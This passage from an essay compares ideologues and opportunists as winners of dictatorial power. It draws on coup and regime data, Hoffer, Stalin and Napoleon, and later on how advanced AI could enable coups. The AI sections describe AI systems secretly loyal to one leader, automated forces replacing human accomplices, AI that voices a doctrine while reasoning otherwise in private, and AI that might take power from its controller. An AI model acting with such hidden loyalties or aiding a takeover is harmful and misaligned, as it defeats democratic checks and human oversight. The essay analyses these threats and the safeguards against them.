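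The famous cases are also weak evidence on whether belief helped these men to win. By Kotkin's account, almost everyone at the top of the Soviet party in the 1920s was a committed anti-capitalist, so the winner was likely to be a believer in any case. Stalin was mostly defeating other believers when he beat Trotsky, Bukharin and Rykov.

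## Does the route to power decide which type wins?

A colonel planning a coup needs a few fellow officers, while a guerrilla leader needs thousands of people who will risk their lives for years. Ideologues might do well by one route and badly by another, so whether they or opportunists win power more often depends partly on how many dictators take each route.

*How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) uses data on 280 regimes up to 2010 to classify how dictatorships began after the Second World War. It counts a government as a dictatorship if fair, competitive elections do not decide who leads it, so many of the rulers in its data had far less than absolute power.

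| Route | Share of new dictatorships | Who can compete | Whose support he needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 45% | Mostly army officers | Other officers |
| Revolution | 19% | Anyone who will take the risk | Fighters or crowds, and some of the public |
| Dismantling a democracy | 15% | Elected leaders | Voters, then his own party |
| Succession in a ruling party | None, as the regime already exists | Senior party figures | Party officials and security chiefs |

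The figure for revolutions combines insurgencies (14%) and popular uprisings (5%). Foreign powers imposed another 16% of the dictatorships, often when they gave up a colony, and ruling elites created the remaining 5% by changing their own rules.

A pattern that holds only in revolutions therefore covers few dictatorships. Even if ideologues had led every dictatorship that began with an insurgency or uprising, about 19% of the total, they would have needed to lead more than about 38% of the others to be a majority overall (0.19 + 0.81 × 0.38 ≈ 0.5). Some of these revolutions clearly did not bring ideologues to power. Idriss Déby, whose rebels took over Chad in 1990, was a former army commander with no notable doctrine. After an uprising drove out Haiti's Duvalier family in 1986, officers on the transitional council prevented the promised move to democracy.

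Many dictators also take over a regime that someone else founded. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), an earlier article by the same three researchers, reports that about 45% of leadership changes in dictatorships ended the regime, and that slightly more than half of those regimes gave way to another dictatorship. So out of 100 leadership changes, about 55 kept the regime under a new leader and about 23 began a new dictatorship. Roughly 70% of the dictators who replaced another dictator therefore inherited his regime, though some were generals who had pushed out other generals.

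### Military coups

*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) reports that soldiers lead most coups and that high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders. Senior officers have usually spent decades in a career that rewards obedience, and governments try not to promote open revolutionaries. The people best placed to stage a coup therefore probably include few ideologues.

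A coup also requires very few believers. Muammar Qaddafi was a 27-year-old captain when he took over Libya in 1969 with a small group of junior officers and 48 rounds of ammunition. Several officers took part without knowing who was leading them, and many others did not resist because they assumed a more senior group was behind it. In Nigeria's first coup, most of the soldiers thought they were on a night exercise. An opportunist can thus use military discipline to get the obedience that an ideologue would have to inspire, and AI might reduce his need for obedient soldiers.

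A coup leader also doesn't need a doctrine in public. Geddes and colleagues observe that officers announcing a coup typically promise things nearly everyone wants, such as order, growth and an end to corruption.

The book chapter *Autocratic Seizures of Power* concludes that officers who seize power are "motivated by their own interests", according to the publisher's summary. Coups were more common where the army was ethnically mixed, and protests and civil conflict had no effect on the likelihood of a coup that changed the regime. These findings are evidence against the idea that officers usually act to protect the rich from a popular revolt. They are weaker evidence about individual motives, since an officer with a grievance about promotion may also have an ideology.

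Some officers had programmes. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) point out that military rulers do not routinely represent the rich, and list governments that redistributed wealth in Egypt after 1952, Burma after 1962, Peru from 1968 to 1980 and Burkina Faso from 1982 to 1987. Civilian ideologues have also gained power by allying with military factions, as the Communists did in Afghanistan and the Ba'th Party, which wanted a single socialist Arab state, did in Syria and Iraq. The Syrian Ba'thists succeeded at the first attempt, but the Afghan Communists needed two and the Iraqi Ba'thists three, because their military allies threw them out of government after the earlier coups.

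Coups therefore probably favour opportunists, mainly because more of them are in a position to try. There is no good evidence that ideological officers are worse at carrying out a coup than cynical ones. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, about half of them successful, but does not classify the plotters by motive. Many plots also end before they become attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups since 1945, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% for attempts but only 41% if the conspiracies are included, and nobody knows how many other plots remained secret.

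### Revolutions and the people who lead them

Insurgencies last about ten years on average, and most end without a rebel victory. A successful coup usually takes a day or two, and its leaders can use soldiers and weapons the government has already paid for. An opportunist with a choice would therefore prefer a coup. Geddes and colleagues write that insurgency "is rarely the strategy of choice", and people tend to resort to it when they have no other way to take power.

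Insurgencies are long and dangerous, which favours ideologues among the people who start them. An insurgent leader also has little power to punish people who leave, so he must consult his followers and keep them reasonably content. By one estimate, 90% of the people who joined the American Communist Party left within a year. But ambitious outsiders with no troops, no party and no chance in an election may also choose insurgency, because it is their only route to power.

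The political scientist Jeff Colgan has tried to measure what revolutionary leaders are like. He counts a leader as revolutionary if he came to power by force, mass protest or other irregular means and his government then transformed the country's main institutions. Colgan looks for major changes in seven areas:

- how the country chooses its executive and what powers the executive has;
- who owns property;
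- how religion relates to the state;
- the official ideology;
- the country's name;
- the legal status of women and ethnic groups;
- whether a revolutionary council governs.

To meet this definition, a government has to make such changes in at least three of these areas. It includes some leaders who took power in coups, such as Qaddafi, and excludes rebels who won and then left society much as it was.

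Colgan's *Measuring Revolution* (2012) applied this method to leaders from 1945 to 2004. Revolutionary leaders tended to be younger, stay in office longer and get into more international conflicts. Colgan later explained the conflicts partly by selection. People who are cautious or fairly satisfied with the status quo are unlikely to start a revolution, so leaders who win one tend to be unusually ambitious and willing to take risks.

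The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because a country may get into a war for reasons unrelated to its leader's personality. Iraq, for example, attacked Iran in 1980 partly because the revolution had weakened the Iranian army. Van Orden (2019), in *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, proposes instead that a leader's identity and emotions make him more likely to gamble. His four case studies test whether this is plausible but don't measure how often it happens.

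Ambition and a taste for risk also don't distinguish ideologues from opportunists. An opportunist who wants a palace may accept the same odds as an ideologue who wants a classless society. An opportunist can also bring about the radical change that Colgan's definition requires, as Mobutu did in Zaire. Because the definition depends on what leaders did in office, it can't show whether ideologues were more likely to win power.

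### Elected leaders who dismantle democracy

Only someone who has already won office can abolish the limits on it. He first has to attract voters who mostly want to keep their democracy, and then needs a party, or at least the army and the public, to accept the change. Parties led three-quarters of the cases in the data of Geddes and colleagues. In Callander's model of elections, candidates who simply want office have an advantage, which suggests that winning office favours opportunists.

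Alberto Fujimori of Peru fits this well. He won the presidency in 1990 after campaigning against drastic market reforms, and introduced them within two weeks of taking office. In 1992 he closed Congress and dismissed judges, and more than 60% of Peruvians supported him in surveys.

A tactically flexible ideologue can take this route too. Hitler came to office legally in January 1933, and that March the German parliament passed an act that let his government make laws without parliament's consent. The Nazis had banned or arrested the Communist deputies and surrounded the building with stormtroopers, but they still needed the votes of Catholic and conservative parties for a two-thirds majority. Hitler won over the Catholics partly by promising to respect the rights of the Church.

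Most elected strongmen stop well short of what Hitler achieved, either because they want no more power or can't get it. Fujimori fled to Japan in 2000 when a bribery scandal broke. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse, reviewing *How Dictatorships Work* in Majalla's *Paths to Power*, notes that the book's data end just as democratic erosion was speeding up. Recent strongmen have worked gradually through courts, parliaments and pressure on the press. The 15% share may therefore understate how often leaders now use this route, but gradual erosion often leaves in place elections they could lose.

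### Hoffer's sequence and the French Revolution

Even if ideologues usually start revolutions, someone else may end up in charge. Eric Hoffer, a self-educated dockworker, argued in *The True Believer* (1951) that mass movements need different kinds of leaders at different stages.

Men of words, such as writers, teachers and priests, come first. They make people stop believing in the existing order, but they usually want reform and are horrified by what follows. Fanatics then take over, because they are at home in chaos and can turn discontent into a movement. Many of them, Hoffer thought, had wanted to do creative work and failed. But fanatics can't stop, and once their old enemies have gone, they start to find new ones within the movement. Finally, practical men of action save the movement by building institutions, relying on drill and coercion more than on enthusiasm. At this stage the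 movement offers careers, so it attracts ambitious people.

Hoffer's practical man of action may believe in the cause and also be good at administration, so he is not necessarily an opportunist. Still, if Hoffer's sequence is right, fanatics often do the dangerous work and then lose power to less zealous people.

France fits the sequence well. The priest Emmanuel Sieyès published an influential pamphlet in 1789 demanding power for the commoners. By 1793 Robespierre and his allies dominated the government. In July 1794 (Thermidor in the revolutionary calendar), Robespierre told the Convention that some of its members were conspirators but would not name them. Any deputy with a guilty conscience now had reason to fear him. The next day the deputies shouted him down and voted to arrest him, and he was guillotined the day after that.

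The men who plotted against Robespierre had mixed motives. Joseph Fouché, who had organised mass killings in Lyon, wanted above all to save his own life. Others, such as Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne, were as radical as Robespierre. The radicals among the plotters did badly afterwards, and the Convention deported Billaud-Varenne to Guiana in 1795. Paul Barras, who was notoriously corrupt, became one of the five directors who ran the next government.

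Neither Robespierre nor Barras had absolute power. Robespierre needed the Convention's votes and was executed after he lost them. Barras was one of five directors. Napoleon came close to absolute power, and he got there through a coup. In 1799 Sieyès, by then also a director, was looking for a general to help him overthrow the government, and he expected to control the one that replaced it. Napoleon took charge within weeks and became emperor in 1804.

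Napoleon is a good example of an opportunist who won absolute power because ideologues had destroyed the old order and then one another. He wrote a pamphlet supporting the Jacobins in 1793, when they ruled, and served Barras two years later. According to the politician Pierre-Louis Roederer, he boasted that he had won over western France by becoming a Catholic and Egypt by becoming a Muslim, and that he would rebuild Solomon's temple if he governed Jews. He kept some of the revolution's work, including equality before the law for men, so he may have believed in parts of it. But he restored slavery in the colonies and created a new nobility.

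Other revolutions skipped the last change of leader in Hoffer's sequence. Mao, Castro and Khomeini led their movements before victory and then ruled until they died or fell ill. Hoffer himself noted that the Fascists and Nazis never replaced their original leaders, and he partly blamed their disasters on this. His sequence is therefore better as advice on how a movement can survive than as a prediction of who will control it. A founder who is both a fanatic and a capable organiser may never let practical men take over.

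### Stalin and the party apparatus

When Lenin died in January 1924, only a few men at the top of the party could compete to succeed him. They needed support in the Politburo, the Central Committee that elected it, and the congresses that elected the Central Committee. Speeches to crowds mattered much less than they had in 1917.

Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922. His staff assigned party members to jobs, making more than 10,000 postings in his first year. Provincial secretaries influenced who went to party congresses, so by helping to choose the secretaries, Stalin could gradually gain a majority in the body that chose his own superiors. The historian James Harris thinks this account exaggerates Stalin's control, because his office was overwhelmed and often knew little about the people it appointed. In his view, many provincial officials backed Stalin because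 he protected them from local rivals. On either account, officials who wanted to keep their jobs had a practical reason to support him.

In early 1923 Lenin recommended that the party remove Stalin as general secretary, but the Central Committee kept him after Lenin's death. Trotsky, the best-known alternative, was in charge of the Red Army until January 1925 and never tried to use it against his rivals. In May 1924 he told a party congress that nobody could be right against the party. An opportunist would hardly have let that principle stop him. It didn't stop Stalin, who used appeals to party unity against his opponents.

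Stalin's rise matches part of Hoffer's sequence, because an organiser defeated more brilliant speakers and writers with the help of many people who wanted secure careers. But Stalin's private papers and his persistence with collectivisation suggest that he was also a believer. Hoffer expected a practical man of action to end the upheaval, whereas Stalin began a new one in the countryside and, in the 1930s, had most of the party's Central Committee shot.

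Party succession favours people who are patient and good at making allies, and a tactically flexible ideologue can be both. Which type wins depends heavily on who has joined the party by the time of the succession. In the 1920s, nearly all the Soviet contenders had joined when members risked exile to Siberia. Forty years later, most senior officials had joined a party that already ruled.

### Why winning parties fill with careerists

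The Bolsheviks had about 24,000 members before the February revolution of 1917 and more than 700,000 by early 1921. Even if all the original members were believers and survived the civil war, they would have made up only about 3% of the party by then. Many of the newcomers were surely sincere, since the civil war made it dangerous to be a Communist. But membership also brought access to jobs in a country with few other employers.

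In *"Left-Wing" Communism*, Lenin wrote that careerists and charlatans, who "deserve only to be shot", inevitably try to get into a ruling party. He added that the party had last opened its doors to workers and peasants in late 1919, when enemy armies were close to Petrograd and advancing on Moscow. New members then had more reason to expect the gallows than a good career. The danger screened new members, but only while it lasted. In 1921 the party expelled more than 100,000 people in a purge aimed largely at careerists and others it considered unreliable.

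The Soviet Communist Party had over three million members and candidates by 1933 and about 19 million by 1990, roughly ten million of them in Russia. When Boris Yeltsin banned it there in 1991, hardly anyone fought to defend it, and its main successor in Russia had only about half a million members a few years later. This is fairly good evidence that most members had joined for practical reasons, although some believers may have lost their faith during the 1980s or seen no point in resisting.

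The practical benefits of Communist Party membership in China are hard to measure. In a 2007 study of urban twins, Hongbin Li and colleagues found that party members earned about 10% more than other people, but the difference disappeared when they compared members with their non-member twins. The party may simply recruit able people from well-placed families who would have earned more anyway, or one twin's membership may help the other. Either way, people who expect a benefit may still join for it, and membership has long been close to essential for anyone who wants high political office.

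In a review in Majalla, Grzymala-Busse describes how patronage fills ruling parties with people who care more about benefits than ideology. She also reports that dictatorships with dominant parties last about twice as long as others. Careerists are useful to a regime because they have something to lose if it falls. They can still serve an ideologue, as they did when Stalin used their support to carry out a doctrine. But when the founders die, the next leader has to come from the people the party has promoted.

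### Taking office without gaining absolute power

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. That is sensible for studying coups, but a general who lasts a week has not won absolute power. Many who last for years don't win it either, because other officers can still remove them.

In the 2014 data of Geddes and colleagues, leaders of military regimes faced a 16–20% chance of losing office by force or pressure in any given year, compared with about 5% for monarchs. If that risk stayed constant, a military leader would have only an 11–17% chance of lasting ten years without being forced out. They classify a regime as military only if other officers can constrain the leader. If one man controls policy and appointments himself, they call the regime personalist, even if he is an officer. The military category therefore excludes coup leaders who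 gain personal control, which makes the remaining leaders look weaker.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik explains how a few rulers escape their allies' control. Insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means. A dictator's allies can deter him from taking more power only by threatening to overthrow him, which is risky, and they often can't tell what he is doing until it is too late.

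An invented example shows how the threat can disappear. Suppose that a dictator's allies value sharing power with him at 10, serving him as subordinates at 5, and a failed coup at 0. If a coup would succeed 60% of the time, it is worth 6 to them on average, so they would rebel if he tried to reduce them to subordinates. Now suppose he quietly replaces the head of the security police, and their chance of success falls to 40%. A coup is then worth 4, less than serving him, so they submit. He can use his new powers to reduce their chances further, until nobody can threaten him.

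Either type could try to go from sharing power to ruling alone, but an ideologue may have more reason to try. If his allies oppose his doctrine, he can't carry it out until he has overcome them. An opportunist who mainly wants wealth can get it while sharing power, and an attempt to rule alone might fail. If it succeeds, an eventual fall becomes more dangerous. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of ousted personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders from dominant-party regimes. This argument is weaker for opportunists who love power itself, because a share of it will never satisfy them.

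Suppose 20 ideologues and 80 opportunists take office. If 30% of the ideologues and 10% of the opportunists go on to win absolute power, 6 of the 14 winners are ideologues. Their share rises from 20% to 43%. To make up a majority of the winners, ideologues in office would need to be more than four times as likely as opportunists to win absolute power.

Some evidence supports such a shift. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, found that revolutions often end in personalist dictatorships, which lack institutions strong enough to restrain or punish the leader. A revolution destroys many of the bodies that could have checked him, and an ideologue may also bring his own disciplined party. Colgan's finding that revolutionary leaders stay in office longer also supports the shift.

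But many personalist rulers, including Mobutu and Trujillo, came from the army and had no doctrine they would have suffered for. The personalist share of dictatorships also rose steadily between 1946 and 2010, and by 2010 personalist regimes rivalled dominant-party ones as the most common kind. Insurgencies and uprisings began only 19% of new dictatorships, so revolutionary ideologues are unlikely to account for most of them.

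## Would AI favour ideologues or opportunists in a seizure of power?

Nobody has taken over a modern state alone, because coups and revolutions need people to carry them out. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power, including in an established democracy.

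They think the people most likely to try to seize power are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The AI they have in mind would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. This was far beyond what AI could do in April 2025, when they wrote.

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup more likely. Leaders might replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey them alone. Someone might build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to him. And a few people might have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, which could help them even with a conventional coup. A large enough lead would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to dominate all rivals. Whoever seized power in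 the country that leads in AI might therefore gain control of the rest of the world.

### Fewer followers

Leaders can win people's support through conviction or money. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and people's reluctance to obey immoral or illegal orders has often held leaders back. AI systems built to obey one man would do so without a cause or a salary. If they replaced his followers, an ideologue's ability to inspire people and an opportunist's ability to pay them would both matter less.

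An advantage in loyalty can disappear quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot fails if any accomplice betrays it, and that each believer has a 99% chance of staying loyal and each paid accomplice has a 95% chance.

| Human accomplices | Chance that no believer betrays the plot | Chance that no paid accomplice does | Ideologue's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 62 to 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
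| 1 | 99% | 95% | 1.04 to 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | None |

With ten accomplices, the ideologue has the same three-to-two advantage as in the earlier invented country. With one accomplice, the advantage has almost gone.

Partial automation could help opportunists by making money more useful for winning supporters, even if full automation would make money useless and help neither type. In the earlier example of two men competing for a state with $100 million a year to spend, the ideologue kept back $30 million for his doctrine. If AI reduced the number of supporters each man needed to ten, the opportunist could pay each one $10 million a year and the ideologue only $7 million, and few people would give up $3 million a year for a doctrine.

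An ideologue who needs only ten people can look for exceptionally devoted ones, since ten are much easier to find than a thousand. But he may not be free to choose them if he needs the help of whoever runs a particular data centre or commands a particular base.

Davidson and colleagues point out that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. Someone who would help in return for wealth or office should expect this and may refuse. A believer who only wants the doctrine carried out has less reason to refuse, as long as he trusts the leader to do it. Shared conviction might therefore still help an ideologue recruit allies during the last stage in which he needs them.

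### Position, access and time

If followers matter less, the people already in charge of AI systems have a much larger advantage over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make AI systems obey the law and ethical norms, not only their leaders, so the systems would not be personally loyal by default. But leaders could use their existing authority to secure that loyalty. A head of state could insist that military systems obey him as commander-in-chief, and the military might deploy them in a crisis before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. A chief executive could demand unrestricted access to his company's best models by arguing that it would make him more productive.

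Neither an ideologue nor an opportunist would need a movement behind him. They wouldn't need to automate everything either, because a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Rapid AI progress also favours people who already hold important positions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human institutions would adapt much more slowly. A revolutionary who started an insurgency when AI began to accelerate might still be fighting when someone else gained a decisive advantage. That would remove one of the routes to power that have given ideologues their best chance, although a revolutionary movement that already governs a state would not face the same delay.

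A tactically flexible ideologue without a position could try to get one by joining an AI company or an army and waiting. But an opportunist could do the same, and would probably enjoy the career more.

### Who would make an attempt?

Althaus and co-authors note that AI could make violence less necessary. A takeover that relied on sophisticated manipulation, with little bloodshed, would attract a wider range of plotters, including people who might be willing to deceive a parliament but would never order troops to fire on a crowd.

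AI could also make an attempt safer, which would probably tempt opportunists more than ideologues. Suppose a powerful man values his present life at 40 and absolute power at 100, and would lose everything if he failed. If he were an opportunist, he would try only if his chance of success were above 40%. If he were an ideologue who also valued carrying out his doctrine at 100, he would try at any chance above 20%. If AI raised the chance from 30% to 50%, it would change only the opportunist's decision, because the ideologue would already have tried at 30%.

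In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. They mention this in passing and offer no survey or experiment to support it. The condition of security is important because history contains very few safe opportunities to seize absolute power, and the number of people who declined dangerous ones is a poor guide to how many would decline a safe one.

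The people best placed to use AI in this way also have a lot to lose. If the man in the example valued his present life at 70, he would need better than a 70% chance. A rich executive or popular president might therefore hold back where a desperate colonel would not. But the executive or president could lose that reluctance if he were about to lose his position, or if he believed a rival would seize power first. Such a fear could move both ideologues and opportunists, and might drive some who would otherwise have been content with the power they had.

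### Could both types use the same strategy?

An ideologue and an opportunist with equally capable AI could follow the same plan. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a broader version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained it in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* The assumption is roughly that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their competitors do to gain resources and then use those resources differently. Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with a machine that only wants to make paperclips. Their different goals might not affect how they behaved until one of them had won.

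In past struggles for power, ideologues and opportunists could not copy each other completely. An opportunist who wanted devoted fighters had to seem sincere, and he might be found out. Carlsmith distinguishes the labour that gets something done from the values that direct it. A guard may do the work of protecting a family's children, but he is there because their parents love them. Rebel leaders have usually needed at least some fighters who cared about the cause, whereas a leader with an automated army could supply all the values himself.

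To use AI this way, its controllers must also get it to do what they want, which researchers call alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that aligned AI would serve whatever goals its controllers had, including malicious ones. If alignment failed without anyone noticing, an ideologue or an opportunist might win power and then lose it to his own AI.

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. He is mainly concerned with competition in the very long run, but several of his doubts also apply to a seizure of power. One is that people who refuse to lie, cheat or steal can't copy every strategy. This would put scrupulous ideologues and scrupulous opportunists at a disadvantage, but it would matter much less to an ideologue who is flexible about tactics.

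People who reflect less may also move faster, even if they are making a mistake by their own standards. A fanatic with no doubts could act while a cautious opportunist was still calculating his chances. A reckless opportunist would have the same advantage over an ideologue who wanted to be sure his AI understood the doctrine.

Carlsmith worries most about what he calls "locust-like" value systems, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Anyone who wants resources for another purpose has to save some of them, and may fall behind. The closest human match is an opportunist who loves power for its own sake, since he can put everything he gains into gaining more. An ideologue has to spend some resources on his doctrine, though he can postpone this until he has won. The same disadvantage applies to an opportunist who wants palaces, but not to an ideologue whose doctrine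 demands endless conquest.

Dogma could also make an ideologue's AI less useful. Althaus and co-authors suggest that fanatics who insist on AI that shares their worldview may lose to people whose AI seeks the truth. But they add that the AI might learn to repeat the doctrine to its users while reasoning realistically in private, much as some fanatical regimes have let their weapons engineers work without ideological interference.

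All of this assumes that rivals have similar AI. If one person has exclusive access to a far better system, he may win with a mediocre strategy, and his rivals may be unable to copy him even if they know exactly what he is doing.

### Does competition keep fanatics out?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect few extreme fanatics in power. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay from April 2026, he argues that most bad rulers would probably still create a good world if they no longer had to fight for power and could reflect on what they wanted. He accepts that some people might do something terrible, such as creating vast numbers of people to torture, but guesses that this would require fanatical dedication "of the kind that isn’t compatible with actively being in power". He thinks competition for powerful positions is so strong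 that the people who hold them need largely intact minds, and that it selects mostly for competence.

Competition for power mostly removes people who are wrong about how to win. That surely includes some fanatics, since a leader who can't tell which of his generals is about to betray him will not last long. But a person can be realistic about how to win while holding bizarre beliefs about what to do with power. Hitler outmanoeuvred Germany's conservatives while planning a racial empire in the east. One reader of the essay replied that the struggle for power selects first for callousness. Habryka's claim is narrower than one about ideologues in general, since most ideologues don't want to torture anyone.

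Competition may restrain fanatics, but only while it lasts. Once a ruler is secure, he can act on beliefs that his rivals would earlier have used against him. Mao began the Great Leap Forward nine years after he won the civil war, and he stayed in power through the famine that followed. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were all loyal AI systems would have even less to fear. He might return to a vision he had put aside during his rise, or adopt a new one that no competitor had tested.

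AI could also shorten the competition for power. Suppose half of the competitors are realists and half are extreme fanatics, and that each year the competition eliminates 10% of the remaining realists and 30% of the remaining fanatics. After ten years, only about 7% of the survivors are fanatics. If AI lets someone win after two years, the figure is 38%.

A leader with very capable AI may not need to be very capable himself. Habryka's argument depends on powerful positions being demanding to hold. If AI did the planning, judged subordinates' loyalty and corrected its owner's mistakes, a man who would have failed in an ordinary struggle for power might succeed. Competition would then select for whatever had put him in control of the AI, which could be a talent for business, winning elections or pleasing superiors.

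### The formula with AI

The table changes some of the numbers for the earlier invented country to illustrate what AI might do. The numbers are not forecasts, because nobody has measured any of the rates.

| | Ideologues among contenders | Ideologues who attempt it | Opportunists who attempt it | Success rates | Ideologues among winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 40% | 10% | 15% and 10% | 40% |
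| AI makes success rates equal | 10% | 40% | 10% | Equal | 31% |
| Opportunists also attempt it three times as often | 10% | 40% | 30% | Equal | 13% |
| Success rates are equal, but more contenders are ideologues | 30% | 40% | 10% | Equal | 63% |

When ideologues and opportunists have equal success rates, the rates cancel out of the formula. The ideologues' share is then the same whether 5% or 95% of attempts succeed, and depends only on the mix of contenders and their willingness to try.

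The last row shows how much the result depends on who holds the relevant positions. If AI makes success rates equal and ideologues remain four times as willing to try, most winners will be ideologues once they make up more than 20% of the contenders. If opportunists become three times as willing as before, that threshold rises to about 43%.

Any such percentage is also less useful when there are few contenders. Thousands of officers could attempt a coup, but perhaps only a few dozen people will ever control the most capable AI. If just one of them tries, the result will depend on that person's motives rather than on an average.

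Safeguards would also change the mix of ideologues and opportunists, by deterring opportunists more. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers audit their systems for hidden loyalties, share access to their best AI with several independent groups, and train it to refuse to help with a coup. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. They suggest that leaders may think about seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, which describes an opportunist better than a determined ideologue.

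Suppose safeguards reduce the share of opportunists who make an attempt from 30% back to 10%. Out of 1,000 contenders, the number who try falls from 310 to 130, including 40 ideologues in both cases. The ideologues' share of winners rises from 13% to 31%, even though the country has become much safer. A higher proportion of ideologues among the winners could therefore mean that safeguards were deterring opportunists.

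### Who controls AI now?

The heads of AI companies reach their positions differently from heads of state, and the public never voted for them. Many founded their companies or joined them early, and kept control by persuading investors to accept it. Their companies' stated missions are weak evidence of what they want, for the same reason that a politician's speeches are.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes in unusual detail how one of these companies divides control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed it on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a separate company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1%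 of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. This implies that four of the seven founders can control it. The share disappears once the number of founders remaining in their joint company has been below three for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, but would keep their say over the special share after doing so.

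In October the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trust's power over the board has no expiry date.

Public shareholders have very little control. Anthropic warned them in the filing that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, so investors paid about $94 billion on these terms.

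Employees other than the founders also receive a special class of shares, which can vote only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that these shares would break ties on some issues. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left.

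This arrangement makes it hard for any one person to control Anthropic through its formal rules. A chief executive would need to keep the support of several co-founders, and the trust's directors could outvote him on the board. But voting rules do not prevent someone from secretly changing what an AI system does. The employees' role could also shrink. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's central business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would improve AI. If this left only a few people doing the work, fewer could notice or resist an abuse of power.

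In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Their loyalty protected Altman from his board, but employees could make the same threat against a chief executive who tried to seize power. They would lose this leverage if AI could replace them.

Founders have long controlled two of the other large American AI developers through shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

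The checks on heads of state vary by country. American voters choose a president, who can be elected only twice. Congress controls spending, courts can block his orders, and the Senate can remove him by a two-thirds vote after an impeachment, though it never has. In China, the Communist Party's Central Committee formally elects the general secretary. Xi Jinping has held that post since 2012 and also heads the commission that commands the armed forces. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018.

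The Chinese government has also shown that it can restrain powerful businessmen. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. This power makes a takeover by the head of a Chinese AI company less likely, but it does not restrain the party's own leader.

Senior military officers mostly rise by promotion, and political leaders can usually dismiss them. In the United States, the president nominates senior officers and the Senate confirms them. Soldiers must also refuse clearly illegal orders, which gives many people a chance to stop a coup. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, military AI systems only followed instructions, and their human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. The researchers want fully autonomous systems to refuse some orders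 even when a commander insists they are legal, but expect many people to be reluctant to trust AI with that decision.

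## Whose goals would be easier to revise after victory?

A dictator whose army and officials were loyal AI systems might stay in power for a very long time. Althaus and co-authors add that medical advances, or a working digital copy of his brain, could let him rule indefinitely. That would be a form of lock-in, in which a set of values or rulers becomes permanent or nearly so. Much would then depend on whether the dictator's goals could change.

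A ruler can change his policy without changing his goals. Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921 while his party still meant to abolish it. Niyazov and Karimov gave up communism but showed no sign of reconsidering their wish to rule. An opportunist drops doctrines easily because they were never his goal. The fair comparison is therefore between the ideologue's attachment to his doctrine and the opportunist's attachment to power and its rewards.

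New policies sometimes lead to new beliefs. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse on whether humanity will reach a very good future, gives the example of polygamy in the Mormon Church. In 1890, under intense pressure from the American government, the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. But the first step required outside pressure, which a ruler with absolute power would not face.

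How easily a winner's goals could change depends on whether he is willing to reflect on them, whether he will trade with people who want other things, how much of the world his goals demand, and how strongly he wants to make them permanent. Ideologues differ among themselves on all of these, and so do opportunists:

| | Dogmatic ideologue | Open-minded ideologue | Opportunist who wants comfort | Opportunist who wants to dominate |
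|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Only within the doctrine | Willing | Willing if it is pleasant | Sees little point |
| Trade | Refuses over sacred values | Often willing | Willing | Only for more power |
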